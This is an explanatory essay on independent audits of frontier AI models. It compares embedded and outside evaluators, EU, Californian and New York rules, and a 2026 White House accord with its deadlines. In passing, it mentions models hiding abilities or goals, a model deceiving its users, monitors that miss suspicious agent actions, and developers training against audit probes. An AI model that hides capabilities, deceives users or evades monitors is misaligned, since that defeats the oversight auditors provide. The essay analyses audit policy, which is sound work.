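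*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and regards AI as a possible threat to humanity. An evaluator with that background may be too ready to see danger, whereas one that depends on a developer may be too slow to report it. Shared beliefs do not prove bias in either direction, and excluding everyone who has worried about AI would exclude many of the people who know how to test it. A blind trial is a fairer check, because it can show whether an auditor flags too many harmless models, as an alarmist one would, or misses too many planted faults, as a compliant one would.

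Government testers avoid the commercial conflict but may face a political one. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce replaced the AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it told both to test models and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center could therefore find it awkward to publish a damaging report on a leading American company, and people abroad may doubt its reports on foreign companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence. They also argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

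### A few insiders or many outsiders

Embedded evaluators have more access to the model, but they are few and work alongside the people they are judging. Outside auditors can be more numerous and independent, but they usually have to work from the model's outputs. Suppose an embedded team would find 80% of a model's faults, and each of five outside auditors would find 30%. If the outside auditors' errors were independent, together they would find 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), slightly more than the embedded team. But if half the faults never show in ordinary outputs, outside auditors cannot find more than 50%, however many of them there are.

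The embedded team's advantage disappears if its findings stay inside the company. If the developer keeps half of them out of the report, the public learns about only 40% of the faults. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. The Forum's signatories likewise regard embedded evaluations as adding to wider outside access rather than replacing it.

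The two kinds of evaluator can also check each other. An embedded team that finds a fault by reading activations can often publish prompts that expose it, and outsiders can then confirm the fault on the public model without special access. This fits the advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, that evaluators should maximise transparency by default and make their work repeatable where feasible. If the embedded team finds no fault, outsiders have no faulty behaviour to reproduce and must rely on the team's account of what it searched and how much it would have missed. The team's independence therefore matters most when it reports that it found nothing.

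## Laws and voluntary commitments that call for audits

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own embedded evaluators and could have chosen to have none. The main rules for frontier AI mostly leave that decision to developers, although a law could take it away. The table compares five of these rules: the European Union's AI Act, the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies it, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

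| Rule | Who is examined | By whom | With what access | After a bad result | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models | The developer | Not specified | The developer must reduce the risk | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models the Commission selects | The Commission or experts it appoints | Queries, other technical means, source code | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model | Permitted |
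| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most powerful models | Qualified outsiders, with two exceptions | "Adequate" access | The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable | Required where appropriate |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outsider required | Not specified | No set consequence | Not mentioned |
| White House accord | The six signatories | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | Not mentioned |

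### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but can do all the testing itself. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

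Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when documents from the developer are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which software sends queries to a model. The wording is probably broad enough to cover reading activations on the developer's servers, but it does not mention activations, so a developer could argue that queries are sufficient.

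The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict sale of the model or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they also apply to a developer that refuses access.

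Article 92 gives the Commission strong powers to evaluate models, but the Commission decides when to use them. These evaluations are more like tax inspections than the yearly audit of a company's accounts, and a model could be on sale for its whole life without being evaluated.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to a regular audit. Signing is voluntary, and developers can follow the code to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

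Appendix 3.5 of that chapter makes outside evaluation the default for signatories' models with systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable arrangements for protecting information. A signatory can forgo outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

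Appendix 3.4 lists what the people testing the model should receive, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside testers. The list includes activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate", along with chains of thought and a version of the model with few safeguards. Appendix 3.4 also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

The words "as appropriate" leave plenty of room for disagreement. The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. An evaluator testing whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus may need only a helpful-only version and enough time, while one who suspects that the model is hiding abilities or goals has a much stronger case for access to the model's activations. The developer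 first decides what is appropriate, and the AI Office can challenge that decision.

Outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the developer's own report on the model, which must explain the developer's choice of evaluator or why it used none. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, as far as confidentiality allows. If the results are bad, the developer compares them with limits it set itself, and must hold back or withdraw the model if the risk exceeds those limits. Under the Code, therefore, only the developer or the Commission can stop a model's release, not the evaluator.

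### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and describe in it how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

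A developer could comply with SB 53 by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 does make a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer writes in its framework that an outside evaluator will examine the activations of each new model and then doesn't allow it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

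Like California's law, which it was amended to closely resemble, New York's RAISE Act relies on published frameworks and incident reports rather than outside audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law gives an auditor a right to see model internals. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, requires an independent auditor, but the auditor needs only records of decisions.

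### Congress and the White House before the accord

Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) of July 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse in late September and President Trump as opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

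In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard would be very hard to meet with evidence from model internals. For example, an auditor could show that a model had deceived its users, and confirm this by experiment, without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would revise that wording.

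In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that, according to PPC Land, gives the government 30 days to review powerful models, compared with 90 in an earlier draft. Fortune (2026) reported that he cancelled a planned signing of the draft in May because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Even the draft was meant as a voluntary collaboration with the companies. Thirty days is about the same as the 20 business days in the EU's Code, so it could be enough for a serious evaluation if the reviewers had suitable access throughout.

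Government reviewers also need to be free to report bad news. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. This arrangement makes findings easier to change and the changes harder for outsiders to notice, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed one.

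### The September accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
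2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The layers resemble how large companies audit their finances. They let the auditor report directly to the board, which matters if managers dislike a finding. But the auditor examines the company's controls rather than the model. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) likewise describes the external assessment as a check on control and monitoring systems.

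This distinction largely determines whether the auditor needs to look inside the model. Suppose a company has software that raises an alert when an AI agent acts suspiciously. An auditor could pick 100 alerts, find that staff investigated 98 of them, and conclude that the control works, without learning how many suspicious actions raised no alert. To find out, the auditor would have to plant bad behaviour and count how much the software missed. If the software reads activations, as some of Anthropic's monitors do, explaining the misses would probably require access to those activations. The accord does not call for an examination of internals, but it could lead to one at a company whose controls depend on them.

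The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be a natural agency to act against a company that broke a public promise. Mascellino reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

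Microsoft and Amazon are not among the accord's six signatories. Developers that have not signed the accord, or that leave it, have no duty under it to give anyone access.

In 2023, an earlier group of companies made similar promises to the White House, including security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord defines the auditor's place inside each company more clearly, but it still does not specify who would do the auditing.

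### The December deadlines

On 3 December, the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. The December list gives SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule:

| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
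| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members, if possible | End of January 2027 |

There is a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

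The companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place, but an audit compares a system with requirements that already exist. The auditors could use that month to criticise the draft standards and help make them testable, but an auditor who helps design a company's controls and later judges them is partly judging their own work. The companies also write the standards themselves, so a company could set one that it already meets.

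The December wording may widen the auditor's task. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed the outside auditor, like the internal team, would "monitor model safety". That is a larger job than checking a company's controls, and it could mean reading activations while the model is in use or reading a monthly summary from the internal team. The contracts will have to specify which, and the schedule doesn't require anyone to publish them.

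Neither the White House statement nor the reports on it name an auditor that any of the six has hired for this purpose, and none of the announced terms mention model internals. OpenAI and Anthropic might try to count their existing embedded evaluators toward the commitment, but it is unclear whether these would qualify, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" while the December statement refers only to an auditor. The difference matters because METR knows how to investigate a misbehaving model and an accounting firm knows how to test whether a company follows its own procedures, but each would probably do the other's job badly at first.

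### Support from outside AI safety

Most early demands for audits of frontier models came from people worried about catastrophic risks. By late 2026, people with quite different reasons had joined them. Curi describes industry, policy specialists and other businesses all looking for a trustworthy way to regulate AI.

Professional auditors are among the strongest supporters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that executives who buy AI systems need to know who assessed them, with what expertise, and what the assessment left out. Schellman sells AI assurance, so its chief executive would gain from a larger market. But Desai also wants rules that would burden audit firms, including minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before work begins, and independent review of audit quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another working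 auditor, gives one reason a firm might want such rules, which is that they keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

The accounting profession is already adapting existing products. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2, a standard examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with technical tests of agents that are repeated every quarter. Frequent retesting suits software that changes often. But these tests are designed for businesses that use agents, and do not need to determine whether a frontier model has a hidden goal.

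Some people who would rather not have a law also support the accord. Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step and sees it as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code, called the accord a start. These supporters agree with safety researchers that outsiders should check the companies' work, but many would oppose giving those outsiders legal powers.

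### The argument over mandatory audits

The most obvious argument for requiring audits by law is that a company can turn away an auditor when audits are voluntary. It is most likely to do this when it expects a bad result or when a competitor is about to release a model. A law can change that decision only if breaking it costs the company more than obeying it. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, or about $385 million a week. If a week's delay for an audit cost it even 1% of a week's revenue, it would lose $3.8 million, more than California's maximum penalty for a single violation. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company would be about $600 million.

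The weak enforcement of New York City's hiring law shows that a law needs more than a large fine. A regulator of frontier AI would need staff who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Supporters also expect a law to make audits comparable. Desai warns that under the accord, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". If one auditor finds serious faults in two of ten models and another finds them in six of ten, readers can't tell whether the second auditor examined worse models or is better at finding faults. If a regulator gave both auditors the same 20 test models, half with planted faults, it could measure how many faults each caught and how many sound models each flagged. Companies could set up such a test voluntarily, but those with lenient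 auditors would have little reason to take part.

Opponents can reply that the methods are too immature to write into law. Auditors of model internals cannot yet show that they catch a high share of the faults that arise naturally. Trump made a cruder version of this objection when he told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". A law that required every model to pass a particular probe would be especially harmful, because it would give developers a strong reason to train against that probe and might keep it in use long after better tools appeared.

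This is a good argument against requiring models to meet a pass mark, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to give auditors access. A law can give auditors the right to read activations and let them choose their tools, much as the EU's Code does. It can also require them to publish how many deliberately planted faults their method catches. Auditors can already use uncertain tools to find a suspicious case and then confirm it by experiment, and a confirmed fault is worth knowing about even if the same tools would have missed ten others. Withholding access until the methods mature would also slow their improvement, because outsiders cannot easily improve tools for models they are not allowed to examine.

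A more practical objection is that there are too few auditors. How serious this is depends on how many companies the law covers. If each of the six signatories released four major models a year, and each model needed six people for a month, the work would take 144 person-months, or 12 people working full time. Even three times as many would be manageable. If the law also covered 1,000 smaller developers, and each needed three people for a month a year, it would take another 250 full-time auditors. Very few people can examine model internals and have no financial ties to the companies, so under a broad law, many audits would probably be done by people who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest.

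Even with the smaller number, the work would come in bursts, because competing companies often release models within days of each other. Desai also points out that a good audit needs both technical evaluators and people experienced in checking company controls. But a legal duty would create steady demand, giving universities and audit firms a reason to train more people. The EU's exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator is a reasonable temporary measure, provided the AI Office checks how hard they looked.

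Mandatory audits could burden small firms. At $25,000 per person per month, a one-month audit by six people would cost $150,000. That is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 15% for one that earns $1 million. Desai supports audits but warns that small developers may be unable to afford them, and wants requirements to match the risk.

California's revenue threshold already follows this principle, since it exempts small companies from the main duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company with efficient training methods could build a very capable model before it had many customers. Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness, since better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. A law could instead use cheap capability tests to decide which models need a full audit, with public funding for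 small firms whose models need one.

The hardest objection to answer is that a compulsory audit may create false confidence. Desai describes customers mistaking limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. A legal requirement could make this worse, because "passed the audit required by law" sounds more impressive than "passed an audit the company paid for", even if the auditor did the same work. If the auditor had only checked that staff followed up on alerts, customers would learn almost nothing from the result about whether the model deceives its users.

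Clearer reports would help with this problem but not solve it, because few customers will read them. The law could also limit the benefits of a clean result. If passing an audit protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would have a strong reason to look for an auditor who found little. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued after the signing that reducing the risks of AI requires "robust legal liability" and regulation. Audits and liability can support each other if a clean report does not excuse the developer but ignoring a bad one counts against it in court. The developer might then prefer not to be audited, which is a good reason to make the audit compulsory.
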